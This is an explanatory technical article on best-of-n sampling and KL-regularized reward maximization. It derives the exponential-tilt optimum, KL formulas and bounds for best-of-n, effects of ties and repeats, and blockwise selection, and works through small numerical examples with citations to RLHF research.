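# Best-of-n sampling as an approximation to KL-regularized reward maximization

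## What are best-of-n sampling and KL-regularized reward maximization?

Best-of-n sampling improves a generative model's outputs without changing the model. It draws n outputs for a given prompt, scores each with a reward function, and returns the one with the highest score. KL-regularized reward maximization instead trains the model to maximize its average reward minus a penalty that grows as its output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probabilities have moved. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method for turning a raw language model into an assistant, uses this objective or a similar one.

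Best-of-n sampling requires no training of the model, but it generates n answers for each one it returns. Reinforcement learning does its extra computation during training, before anyone uses the model. Both methods push outputs toward higher reward, often using the same reward function, and they sometimes produce similar results. To measure how similar, we need to describe both methods in the same terms, as probability distributions over outputs.

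### The basic terms, with three answers

A policy is any rule that assigns a probability to every possible output for each prompt. A language model is a policy. It builds an output one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, but it is simpler here to treat a complete output as a single item with a single probability. The procedure "draw sixteen outputs and keep the best" is also a policy, because it produces each output with some definite probability. The reference model, π_ref, is the model before any optimization, and best-of-n draws its samples from it.

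Suppose the reference model has only three possible answers to some prompt: A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.2. A real model has a vast number of possible outputs, which matters a good deal for some results, but three are enough to check every formula by hand. A reward function assigns a number to each output. Let A have reward 0, B reward 1 and C reward 2, so that the rarest answer is also the best. The reference model's average reward is then 0.3·1 + 0.2·2 = 0.7. In practice the reward usually comes from a reward model, a second neural network that learns from human judgments about which of two outputs is better. This score is called a proxy reward because it stands in for the true reward, which reflects what people actually want and can't be observed directly.

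Best-of-n draws n independent outputs from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. The winner scores no higher than r exactly when all n draws score no higher than r, which happens with probability F(r)ⁿ. Here F(r) is the reward quantile, the share of the reference model's outputs that score no higher than r. In the example, F(0) = 0.5, F(1) = 0.8 and F(2) = 1. With n = 2, the winner is A with probability 0.5² = 0.25 and either A or B with probability 0.8² = 0.64, so it is B with probability 0.39 and C with probability 0.36. The average reward rises from 0.7 to 1.11. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove the general formula in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. For any finite set of outputs with distinct rewards, the probability that best-of-n returns a given output is the nth power of the share of reference outputs that score no higher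 than it, minus the nth power of the share that score strictly lower. The rewards affect these probabilities only through their ranking, so best-of-2 would return C exactly as often if its reward were 20 instead of 2.

The KL divergence of a new policy π from the reference model is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)],

where the sum runs over all outputs y. The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, that is, how many times more probable an output is under the new policy than under the reference model. KL is therefore the average log density ratio over the new policy's own outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-2 in the example the density ratios are 0.5, 1.3 and 1.8, and the KL comes to 0.25·log 0.5 + 0.39·log 1.3 + 0.36·log 1.8 ≈ 0.14 nats. A policy that always answers C has a density ratio of 5 on its only output and a KL of log 5 ≈ 1.61 nats,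 which is the farthest any policy can get from this particular reference model. KL is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is infinite if the new policy can produce something that the reference model never would. Beirami and colleagues give the usual reason for wanting it small: the smaller the KL, the more of the reference model's capabilities survive.

Win rate is the probability that an output of the new policy scores higher than an independent output of the reference model. For best-of-2, C beats A or B with probability 0.36·0.8 and B beats A with probability 0.39·0.5, so the win rate is about 0.48. With only three answers, ties are frequent (probability 0.31), and counting each tie as half a win raises the win rate to 0.64. If there were so many possible outputs that ties never happened, best-of-2 would win with probability 2/3, because each of the three independent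 draws is equally likely to be the best and two of them belong to best-of-2. For general n this probability is n/(n+1), which Beirami and colleagues show is an upper limit on the win rate of best-of-n for any reference model.

### Where the comparison came from

The KL penalty came first, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019). The paper trained a language model by reinforcement learning against a reward model and subtracted β·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] from the reward of each output, so the average deduction was β times the KL divergence of π from π_ref.

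In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using proximal policy optimization (PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm) with the same KL term in the reward. They included the term to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days. In an appendix, they used best-of-n, with n as high as 2048, to test how good a scoring function remains under heavy optimization. They chose it because it was simple to run, though inefficient, and noted that order-preserving changes to the scores don't affect it. They tested three reward models and ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap with a human-written summary. Optimizing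 ROUGE gave clearly worse summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues also remark in that appendix that, at equal average reward, human labelers judged the best-of-n and PPO summaries to be of similar quality, even though the PPO policy had moved farther from its starting point in KL. Later theorists would try to explain this observation. The appendix does not show the data, so it is hard to know how similar the quality was.

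A year later, another OpenAI team compared the methods quantitatively in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021). They taught GPT-3 to answer questions using a web browser, first by imitating human demonstrations and then by optimizing against a reward model. For the second step, they tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, as well as best-of-4, best-of-16 and best-of-64. With the 175-billion-parameter model, human judges preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the imitation-trained model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning. Adding reinforcement learning to best-of-n brought hardly any further benefit.

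This result is weaker evidence about the two methods than it looks, because most of the explanations Nakano and colleagues offered concern the set-up. Sixty-four attempts use far more computation per question, and in a browsing task each attempt can visit different websites, so the selection benefits from hindsight. The reward model had also learned mainly from outputs of the imitation and best-of-n policies, which may have made its errors harder for best-of-n to exploit than for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also has hyperparameters to tune. The paper also describes a way to estimate best-of-n performance that later work uses constantly. Instead of drawing n fresh outputs for every trial, one draws a larger batch once, sorts it by reward, and averages the best-of-n result over all subsets of size n. A batch of four contains six pairs. The top output has the highest reward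 in three of them, the second in two and the third in one, so their weights for best-of-2 are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. The same batch can be used for best-of-3.

A 2022 OpenAI article organized these observations into a framework for studying Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The article proposed evaluating an optimized policy by its average true reward, which measures how well the optimization worked, and its KL from the reference model, which measures how much optimization took place. KL can be compared across methods because its definition does not depend on the method. For example, resampling from the reference model until an output falls in a chosen set gives a KL equal to the negative logarithm of that set's probability. In OpenAI's summarization work, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true reward began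 to fall. Best-of-n would need n of about 60,000 to reach the same KL, because its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. Best-of-n raised reward more per nat than reinforcement learning at small KL budgets, but required too much computation to be practical at large ones.

Measuring both methods by KL divergence makes it possible to ask how close best-of-n comes to the best possible policy at a given KL. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024), Yang, Salamatian and colleagues found conditions under which the two methods agree in the limit of long outputs, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) continues that work. Experimenters still compare the two methods. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a law relating true reward to the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model kept its form when the ideal KL-regularized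 policy replaced best-of-n.

### The penalized problem and the constrained problem

There are two standard ways to write down the trade-off between reward and movement. The penalized problem is to find the policy that maximizes

J(π) = E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where E_π[r] is the average reward of the policy's outputs and β is a positive number that fixes the price of a nat in units of reward. At β = 1, a change to the policy that costs one more nat of KL is worth making only if it brings more than one extra point of average reward. The constrained problem has a budget instead of a price: maximize E_π[r] among all policies whose KL from the reference model is at most K.

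Practitioners use both approaches. Ziegler and colleagues sometimes held β constant and sometimes adjusted it during training to reach a KL value chosen in advance. Some papers use β for the inverse of the coefficient on the KL penalty, so that a larger β means more optimization.

The penalized problem has an exact solution. Fix a prompt. The unknowns are the probabilities π(y), one for each output, and they have to add up to one. A Lagrange multiplier λ takes care of that condition: add λ(Σ π(y) − 1) to the objective, differentiate with respect to each π(y) separately, and set every derivative to zero. The result, for each output y, is

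r(y) − β(log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0.

(The stray 1 comes from differentiating π·log π.) Neither β nor λ depends on y, so they can go into a constant:

log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + constant.

Exponentiating both sides, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities sum to one, gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

This is the exponential tilt of the reference model, which multiplies the reference probability of each output by the exponential of its reward over β and then rescales. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the calculation in the same steps.

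For the three answers at β = 1, the multipliers are 1, e ≈ 2.72 and e² ≈ 7.39. The unnormalized weights are 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478, which sum to Z ≈ 2.793, so the optimal policy gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Its average reward is 1.35 and its KL from the reference model is 0.32 nats, so J(π*) = 1.35 − 0.32 ≈ 1.03. The reference model, whose KL is zero, has J = 0.7. For reward models of the kind that Nakano and colleagues trained, a gap of one point between two answers corresponds to odds of e to 1 (a probability of about 73%) that a human prefers the higher-scoring one. At β = 1, the tilt also multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the higher-scoring answer rather than the other by e.

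Rearranging the derivative condition shows that, at the optimum, r(y) − β·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] is the same for every output. This quantity is the output's net reward, meaning its reward minus its share of the penalty. If net rewards differed, shifting a little probability from an output with a lower one to an output with a higher one would improve the objective. In the example, the net rewards are 0 + 1.03 for A, 1 + 0.03 for B and 2 − 0.97 for C, so all three equal 1.03, which is also β·log Z. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) bases a training loss on this property, because samples from one policy are enough to test whether another policy satisfies it.

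Adding a constant to every reward does not change the policy, because Z absorbs it. Doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving β. Every output that the reference model can produce keeps some probability, however low its reward. As β grows, the policy approaches the reference model, and as β shrinks toward zero, the probability concentrates on the output with the highest reward.

Physicists know the exponential form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007 independently derived it as the optimal policy for control problems with KL costs, before anyone applied it to language models.

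KL itself is responsible for the exponential. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, illustrate this with a distribution that has two humps, at −2 and at 2, and a reward that is highest at 2. With a KL penalty the optimal policy makes the hump near 2 heavier and the hump near −2 lighter. With a penalty based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to travel, the optimal policy slides each point x to 1 + x/2 and so carries the whole left-hand hump toward the reward. Reweighting what the reference model already produces is something that the KL-regularized optimum has in common with best-of-n, and it is a large part of why the comparison makes sense at all. (With infinitely many outputs the optimum also needs Z to be finite. For a finite set it always is.)

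### How far a policy falls short

Any other policy, best-of-n included, does worse on the penalized objective than π*, and there is an exact expression for how much worse. Solve the formula for the tilt for the reward:

r(y) = β·log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β·log Z.

Now take an arbitrary policy π and put this expression in place of r(y) in J(π):

J(π) = Σ π(y) · {β·log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β·log Z − β·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]}.

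The reference probabilities cancel, and what remains is

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the highest possible value of the objective is β·log Z, and π* is the only policy that reaches it. This proves the earlier result a second time, without calculus and with uniqueness thrown in. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives essentially this proof. Subtracting gives the shortfall identity:

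J(π*) − J(π) = β·KL(π‖π*).

The KL on the right compares the policy with the optimum, while the KL in the penalty compares it with the reference model.

At β = 1, the best-of-2 objective is 1.11 − 0.14 = 0.97 and the optimum is 1.03, so the shortfall is 0.058 when computed from unrounded values. Computing KL(π‖π*) directly from the best-of-2 probabilities (0.25, 0.39, 0.36) and the optimal probabilities (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) gives the same value. For best-of-3, whose probabilities are (0.125, 0.387, 0.488), the shortfall and the KL divergence are both 0.025. The reference model falls short by 0.33.

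For a fixed β, a policy is nearly optimal exactly when its distribution is close to π*, so a very different policy cannot come close to the best trade-off. This is why much of the theory of best-of-n consists of bounding a KL divergence to a tilted distribution, because such a bound also gives a guarantee about reward.

When β is small, though, a policy can nearly maximize the objective and still differ greatly from the optimal policy. A shortfall of 0.05 reward points at β = 1 limits the KL between the two to 0.05 nats, so they must be very similar. At β = 0.01, the same shortfall allows a KL of 5 nats.

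### From a price to a budget

The tilt π* that solves the penalized problem for some β also solves the constrained problem when the budget K equals π*'s KL from the reference model. By the shortfall identity, any other policy within that budget has a lower J than π*. Its KL penalty is no larger, so its average reward must be lower.

What remains is to match each budget with a price, and for this it helps to work with 1/β, the strength of the tilt. The average reward of the tilted policy is the derivative of log Z with respect to 1/β, and the variance of the reward is the second derivative. Since the KL equals (1/β)·E[r] − log Z, its derivative works out as 1/β times the variance of the reward under the tilted policy, as *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) shows. A variance is never negative, so the KL never falls as the tilt gets stronger, and it strictly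 rises as long as the outputs differ in reward. Each K between zero and the maximum therefore corresponds to exactly one β. For the three answers the correspondence looks like this:

| β | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Average reward | K (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no optimization (β → ∞) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
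| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| reward only (β → 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

Beyond log 5 ≈ 1.61 nats a larger budget buys nothing, because the policy already gives the best answer every time.

Yang and colleagues prove the constrained result directly and give a version of the shortfall identity for it. If a policy satisfies the KL limit K and its average reward is within ε of the best possible under that limit, then its KL from the optimum is at most ε/β, where β is the KL penalty weight corresponding to K.

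The matching holds separately for each prompt. Suppose a second prompt has the same three reference probabilities but rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. At β = 1 the optimal policy for this prompt stays close to the reference, with a KL of about 0.003 nats, because there is little reward to gain. A budget of 0.32 nats on every prompt would tilt the policy much more here than a common β would. Best-of-2 depends only on the ranking of the rewards, so its KL is 0.14 nats on both prompts.

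### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

The exponential tilt has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior by a likelihood and rescales the result. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference model as the prior, the reward as evidence with likelihood exp(r(y)/β), and the KL-regularized optimum as the posterior.

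To make this precise, they introduce a yes-or-no event O, "optimality", and let exp(r(y)) be the probability of O given the output y. Probabilities cannot exceed one, so their proof assumes that rewards are never positive. It also sets β = 1. Neither assumption is very restrictive when rewards have a maximum, because subtracting that maximum from every reward doesn't change the tilted distribution, and β can be absorbed by rescaling the reward. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the argument for general β. In their example, the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, so the posterior is the distribution of texts the reference model would write, given that the text is inoffensive.

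In the three-answer example, subtracting 2 from each reward gives −2, −1 and 0, so the likelihoods are 0.14, 0.37 and 1. The probability of O under the reference model is 0.5·0.14 + 0.3·0.37 + 0.2·1 ≈ 0.38, and Bayes' rule gives C a posterior probability of 0.2/0.38 ≈ 0.53, as before. In these terms, the penalized objective is the evidence lower bound, which statisticians maximize when they approximate a posterior by variational inference (searching a family of distributions for the closest match). The bound is below log 0.38 by exactly KL(π‖π*), so the shortfall identity gives the error of the approximation.

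Korbak and colleagues argue from this that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for thinking about fine-tuned language models. The ideal policy under pure reward maximization repeats the top-scoring output forever. That would be a poor language model even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, and they cite reports of lost fluency and diversity in translation, dialogue and code generation. Methods outside reinforcement learning that minimize a divergence from a target distribution get results comparable to those of KL-regularized training. Korbak and colleagues infer that the good results come from minimizing the divergence and that the reward maximization is incidental.

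The Bayesian argument is a fair account of where the KL penalty comes from, but perhaps a weaker one of what the trained policy is. For any β above zero, the Bayesian and reward-maximization descriptions give the same optimal distribution, so observing a policy that has reached the optimum can't favor either one. The likelihood is also a convention. Nobody observed the event O, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that exponentiating the reward is only the standard way to turn it into a distribution. They also note that the Bayesian view did not explain why average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL in one large RLHF experiment, and that it offered little help in choosing hyperparameters such as β.

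The AI alignment paper *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) still uses this interpretation to describe a fine-tuned model as the pretrained model conditioned on an observation, with β determining how much weight the observation carries. A strong KL penalty produces a small update, and as the penalty approaches zero, the update becomes equivalent to taking the reward as certain truth.

The paper's most helpful point for understanding best-of-n is its distinction between choosing a target distribution and sampling from it. One way to get samples is to train a network, but this can fall short because a network with limited parameters may be unable to represent the posterior exactly. Another is to filter the reference model's outputs at inference time. Best-of-n seems to belong to this second group, but it starts with the procedure, and one has to work out from that which target distribution,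 if any, it samples.

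## Why does best-of-n move a model by about log n?

Best-of-n makes the reference model's highest-reward outputs about n times as probable, which raises their log probability by about log n. The winner usually ranks slightly below the very top, so the KL divergence is lower than log n, by nearly one nat when n is large. If no two draws can coincide or tie, the KL divergence is exactly log n − (n−1)/n for any reward function. If they can, this value is an upper bound, and sometimes a very loose one.

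### The distribution of the winner

Suppose for now that the reference model has so many possible outputs, each so improbable, that repeats and ties never happen. Replace each output's reward with its quantile F. The quantile of a random output from the reference model is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, since a tenth of the outputs fall in the bottom tenth of the ranking, half fall in the bottom half, and so on. For selection, drawing an output and scoring it is therefore equivalent to drawing a uniform random number.

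Best-of-n keeps the largest of n such numbers, which is below u with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the winner's quantile a density of n·uⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single draw. The density ratio of an output with reward r is therefore

n·F(r)ⁿ⁻¹.

For n = 4, an output with median reward becomes half as probable (4·0.5³ = 0.5), one at the 90th percentile 2.9 times as probable, and one at the very top 4 times as probable. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) point out in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that the KL-regularized optimum has the same general form, but with an exponential of the reward instead of a power of its quantile.

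### The KL divergence

KL is the average log density ratio over the winners, so

KL = log n + (n−1)·E[log F(winner)].

The remaining average doesn't need an integral. If u is uniform, −log u has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The winner has the largest F and so the smallest −log F, and the smallest of n independent exponential variables with mean 1 has mean 1/n. The average of log F over winners is therefore −1/n, which gives

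KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

| n | KL (nats) | log n | Share of reference outputs that become less probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.39 | 63% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.77 | 83% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.16 | 94% |
| 1000 | 5.91 | 6.91 | 99.3% |

OpenAI's 2022 article explains why log n would be a reasonable first guess. Best-of-n resembles sampling from the top 1/n of the distribution, and a policy that did exactly that would make each of those outputs n times as probable, for a KL of log n. When n is large, the best sample lands in the top 1/n only about 63% of the time and otherwise comes from lower down. This spread makes the KL about one nat less than log n, so reaching 10 nats requires a log n of about 11, which matches the article's figure of 60,000 draws.

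Replacing the reward function with F removed it from the calculation. Gui and colleagues prove that if a policy's density ratio depends only on the quantile, its KL depends only on how it reweights quantiles. Best-of-n therefore has the same KL on every prompt when there are no repeats or ties.

Gui and colleagues consider this an advantage of best-of-n. Estimating the KL between two language models from samples is hard, and a training process that optimizes against the estimate can exploit its errors. Best-of-n needs no such estimate. The disadvantage is that best-of-n moves the model just as far when there is nothing to gain. If the reward model gave each output a fixed random score, best-of-16 would still move 1.84 nats from the reference model without improving the outputs.

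*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) observes that running best-of-n on the outputs of best-of-n is the same as running best-of-n² on the reference model. The KL of the combined procedure is larger than the sum of the KLs of the two steps, because the second round favors the same outputs as the first. Each round of best-of-2 moves 0.19 nats from its own starting point, but two rounds make best-of-4, which is 0.64 nats from the reference model.

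### No output becomes more than n times as probable

F is at most 1, so the density ratio n·Fⁿ⁻¹ is at most n. The same limit holds when outputs repeat or tie, because best-of-n can return an output only if at least one of the n draws produced it, and the probability of that is at most n times the output's reference probability. This argument doesn't depend on the reward, so the limit holds even for a reward function designed to be harmful. The limit matters for safety when a reward model gives a rare output an extreme score. Under best-of-16, an output with a reference probability of one in a million still has a probability of at most 16 in a million.

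Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, write the ratio in a form that makes the limit visible without assuming a continuum of outputs. Let F⁻ be the share of reference outputs that score strictly lower than the output in question. The exact probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ, divided by the reference probability F − F⁻, equals

Fⁿ⁻¹ + Fⁿ⁻²·F⁻ + … + (F⁻)ⁿ⁻¹.

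This sum has n terms, each between 0 and 1. For a rare output, F and F⁻ are almost equal, and the sum is close to n·Fⁿ⁻¹. For the worst output, F⁻ is zero and only the first term is nonzero, since best-of-n returns the worst output only when all n draws produce it.

Schweisthal and colleagues use this form to estimate density ratios from ranks. Many companies can sample from a model only through an interface that returns text but no probabilities, so they can't compute the ratio directly. Suppose a logged answer beats 8 of 10 fresh samples, with no repeats. It beats both answers in 28 of the 45 possible pairs of competitors, so its estimated density ratio under best-of-3 is 3·28/45 ≈ 1.87. The estimate is correct on average with n − 1 or more fresh samples.

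Some policies with a density ratio of at most n have a higher win rate than best-of-n. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that if the density ratio can be at most M, the policy with the highest win rate samples only from the top 1/M of the reference model's outputs. With M = 4, that policy wins 87.5% of comparisons with the reference model, while best-of-4 wins 80%. Its KL from the reference model is also higher, at 1.39 nats compared with 0.64 for best-of-4.

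### The other direction

KL divergence is not symmetric. Averaging over the reference model's outputs instead of the winners gives

KL(π_ref‖best-of-n) = n − 1 − log n,

because the average of −log F for a single draw is 1. The values are 1.61 nats at n = 4, 12.2 at n = 16, 58.8 at n = 64 and 992 at n = 1000, so this direction grows almost as fast as n itself.

These numbers measure how easily one can tell the two policies apart. On average, a single output from best-of-64 gives 3.17 nats of evidence that it did not come directly from the reference model, while one from the reference model gives 58.8 nats of evidence that it did not come from best-of-64. The second number is much larger because most of the reference model's outputs have almost no chance of being selected by best-of-64. For example, an output with median reward becomes about 10¹⁷ times less probable. The usual KL barely reflects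 this because it averages over best-of-64's outputs, which almost never include such outputs, so a KL of about 3 nats makes the change sound smaller than it is.

Total variation distance gives a more intuitive sense of scale. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. Between best-of-64 and the reference model, it is 0.92. The difference is largest for the event that the output ranks above the 93.6th percentile, which happens 98.5% of the time with best-of-64 and 6.4% of the time with the reference model.

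Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind train a model to imitate best-of-n with a single draw per answer by minimizing a weighted mixture of both directions of KL. Minimizing the KL from best-of-n to the policy pushes the policy to cover everything best-of-n might return, and they can estimate this KL from best-of-n samples. The reverse KL pushes it to concentrate on what best-of-n makes likely. If the policy starts as the reference model and n = 16, the first KL is initially 1.84 nats and the reverse KL is 12.2 nats. In a summarization test with n = 8, training on an equal mixture reduced both divergences and raised reward quantiles about as much as training on the reverse KL alone.

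### Repeated outputs and ties

OpenAI's article gives the KL formula for distributions with no point masses, meaning no single output has positive probability. Language models don't meet this condition, because every output they can produce has positive probability. In practice, the formula's accuracy depends on how large those probabilities are. Many later papers used the formula as if it were exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound.

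In their simplest example, the reference model outputs heads or tails with equal probability, and heads has the higher reward. Best-of-n returns tails only when every draw is tails, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The true KL is 0.13 nats at n = 2 and 0.46 at n = 4, where the formula gives 0.19 and 0.64. At n = 16 best-of-n almost always returns heads, and the KL is within a thousandth of a nat of log 2 ≈ 0.69. It can't exceed log 2, because that is the KL between a policy that always returns heads and a fair coin. The formula keeps growing with n, giving 1.84 at n = 16 and 5.91 at n = 1000.

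The three answers from the previous section are a milder case. With n = 4, best-of-n returns A with probability 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, B with probability 0.8⁴ − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.347 and C with probability 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.590. The density ratios are 0.125, 1.157 and 2.952, so

KL = 0.0625·log 0.125 + 0.347·log 1.157 + 0.590·log 2.952 ≈ 0.56,

compared with 0.64 from the formula.

On the quantile line, A occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.5, B from 0.5 to 0.8 and C from 0.8 to 1. The largest of four uniform numbers tends to fall near the right-hand end of whichever stretch it lands in, and the formula counts this crowding as movement away from the reference model. But every point in a stretch stands for the same answer, so the crowding doesn't affect which answer is returned. Beirami and colleagues prove that the gap between the formula and the true KL is exactly this unobservable movement. For each output, the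 gap includes the KL between the distribution of the winner's position within the output's stretch and a uniform distribution there, weighted by the probability that best-of-n returns the output. None of these terms can be negative, so the formula never underestimates the KL.

They also bound the gap. If no output has a reference probability above δ, the gap is at most 2n(n−1)·δ, so the formula is accurate when n²δ is much less than 1. A sharper version of the bound replaces δ with the probability that two independent draws are identical. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs among n draws, so the sharper bound is four times the expected number of matching pairs, and the formula is accurate when matches are very unlikely.

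This condition is sufficient but far from necessary. With a million equally likely outputs and n = 1000, the bound on the gap is 2 nats, while the actual gap is less than a millionth of a nat. For uniform distributions, the formula stays accurate until n approaches the number of outputs, when the true KL levels off. The KL can never exceed log(1/ε), where ε is the reference probability of the best output, so the formula eventually fails as n grows for any model with a finite number of outputs.

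For long answers to open questions, any particular text is so improbable that the formula is essentially exact, but it can be loose for short factual answers. Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, on prompts that included "What is the capital of France?" and found the formula loose at n of about 20 when the prompt left little room for variation. They picked these prompts by hand to illustrate the effect, so the tests don't show how common it is. One of their two reward functions was the model's own log probability for the answer, which makes repeats of the winner as common as they can be because the best output is also the most probable one. They saw similar trends when they rewarded short answers instead.

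Published comparisons that plotted best-of-n using the formula therefore put it at a disadvantage. Its actual KL divergence was smaller than the plots showed, so its reward at a given KL was at least as good as reported.

Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator for cases where the formula is doubtful. It needs the reference probability ε of the output that best-of-n returned:

(1−ε)ⁿ·[log n + (n−1)·log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + [1−(1−ε)ⁿ]·log([1−(1−ε)ⁿ]/ε).

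The estimator treats the returned output as the best one possible, occupying the top stretch of width ε on the quantile line, and treats everything below it as a continuum. The first term is the smooth formula's contribution for the continuum, and the second is the exact contribution of the top stretch. If ε is the probability of the best output, the result is provably an upper bound on the KL. But the returned output may not be the best one. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimator is still an upper bound on average, and tens of thousands of random numerical tests support this, but they have no proof. For the three answers at n = 4, the estimator's average is 0.61, between the true KL of 0.56 and the smooth formula's 0.64.

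The analysis so far assumes that different outputs have different rewards, but outputs often tie. A programming task may score every solution as pass or fail, so that thousands of different programs get the same reward. Suppose the reference model passes 10% of the time and best-of-16 picks at random among the passing solutions. Best-of-16 then passes 81% of the time, and its KL is 1.42 nats instead of the 1.84 it would be without ties, even if no two programs are the same. Breaking ties by a fixed but arbitrary order, as theoretical papers sometimes do for convenience, would raise the KL back to 1.84 without changing the pass rate.

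Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, gives a proof that covers ties and repeats together. It uses the data-processing inequality, by which passing samples from two distributions through the same procedure, even a random one, can't increase the KL between them. Here one distribution is that of a uniform random number between 0 and 1, and the other is that of the largest of n such numbers. (Mroueh uses exponential variables, but uniform ones work equally well.) The procedure converts a number to the reward at that quantile, then picks an output with that reward, in proportion to the outputs' probabilities under the reference model. A single random number gives an output of the reference model, and the largest of n gives an output of best-of-n. The KL between the distributions of the numbers is log n − (n−1)/n, so the KL between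 the two policies is at most that.

The inequality becomes an equality when one can recover the random number from the output, which requires a continuous range of rewards and only one output for each reward. The coin is far from meeting this condition, since heads shows only that the number was in the upper half.

Mroueh's argument also applies to other divergences, so the values given earlier for the reverse KL and total variation are upper bounds too. It also shows that the Rényi divergence of order α for best-of-n is at most log(n^α/(α(n−1)+1))/(α−1). This bound approaches the KL formula as α approaches 1, and it approaches log n, the logarithm of the largest possible density ratio, as α goes to infinity.

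### Selection at every step

Selection can also happen while a model is still writing. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) introduced a blockwise version, in which the model writes n candidate continuations of, say, 16 tokens. A scorer trained to evaluate unfinished text picks the best, and the model continues from there. A user sees the first words after one block instead of waiting for n complete answers, and a much smaller n can reach a similar reward.

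The KL of the full output is larger, though. The log density ratio of a text is the sum of the log density ratios of its blocks, each conditional on the text before it, so the KL divergences of the blocks add up. Every block contributes at most log n − (n−1)/n. Beirami and colleagues prove that the total is at most this amount multiplied by the average number of blocks. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports such bounds for conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, with blocks of 16 tokens:

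| Candidates per block | Upper bound on KL, blockwise (nats) | Upper bound on KL, whole answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.87 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 9.43 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 18.11 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 27.73 | 1.84 |

The two columns differ by a factor of about 15, which implies that answers are about 15 blocks long. Both columns give upper bounds, so the true values could be well below them. The limit on the density ratio also multiplies across blocks, from n when best-of-n is applied to the whole answer to n^T when it is applied to each of T blocks.

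A larger KL can be justified by the reward it brings. Consider 16 coin flips with one point for each head. Choosing the better of two flips at every step gives heads 75% of the time, for an average of 12 points. This takes 32 flips and has a KL of 16·0.13 ≈ 2.09 nats. Choosing the best of n complete sequences reaches the same average when n is about 30, which takes 480 flips and has a KL of about 2.36 nats. Selecting at every step therefore uses fewer flips and less KL in this example. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyzes additive rewards of this kind in general. The probability that a whole sequence scores far above average falls exponentially with its length, so selecting among complete sequences becomes less and less efficient. The exact exponential tilt avoids this problem because tilting each symbol separately gives the same reward and KL as tilting the whole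 sequence.

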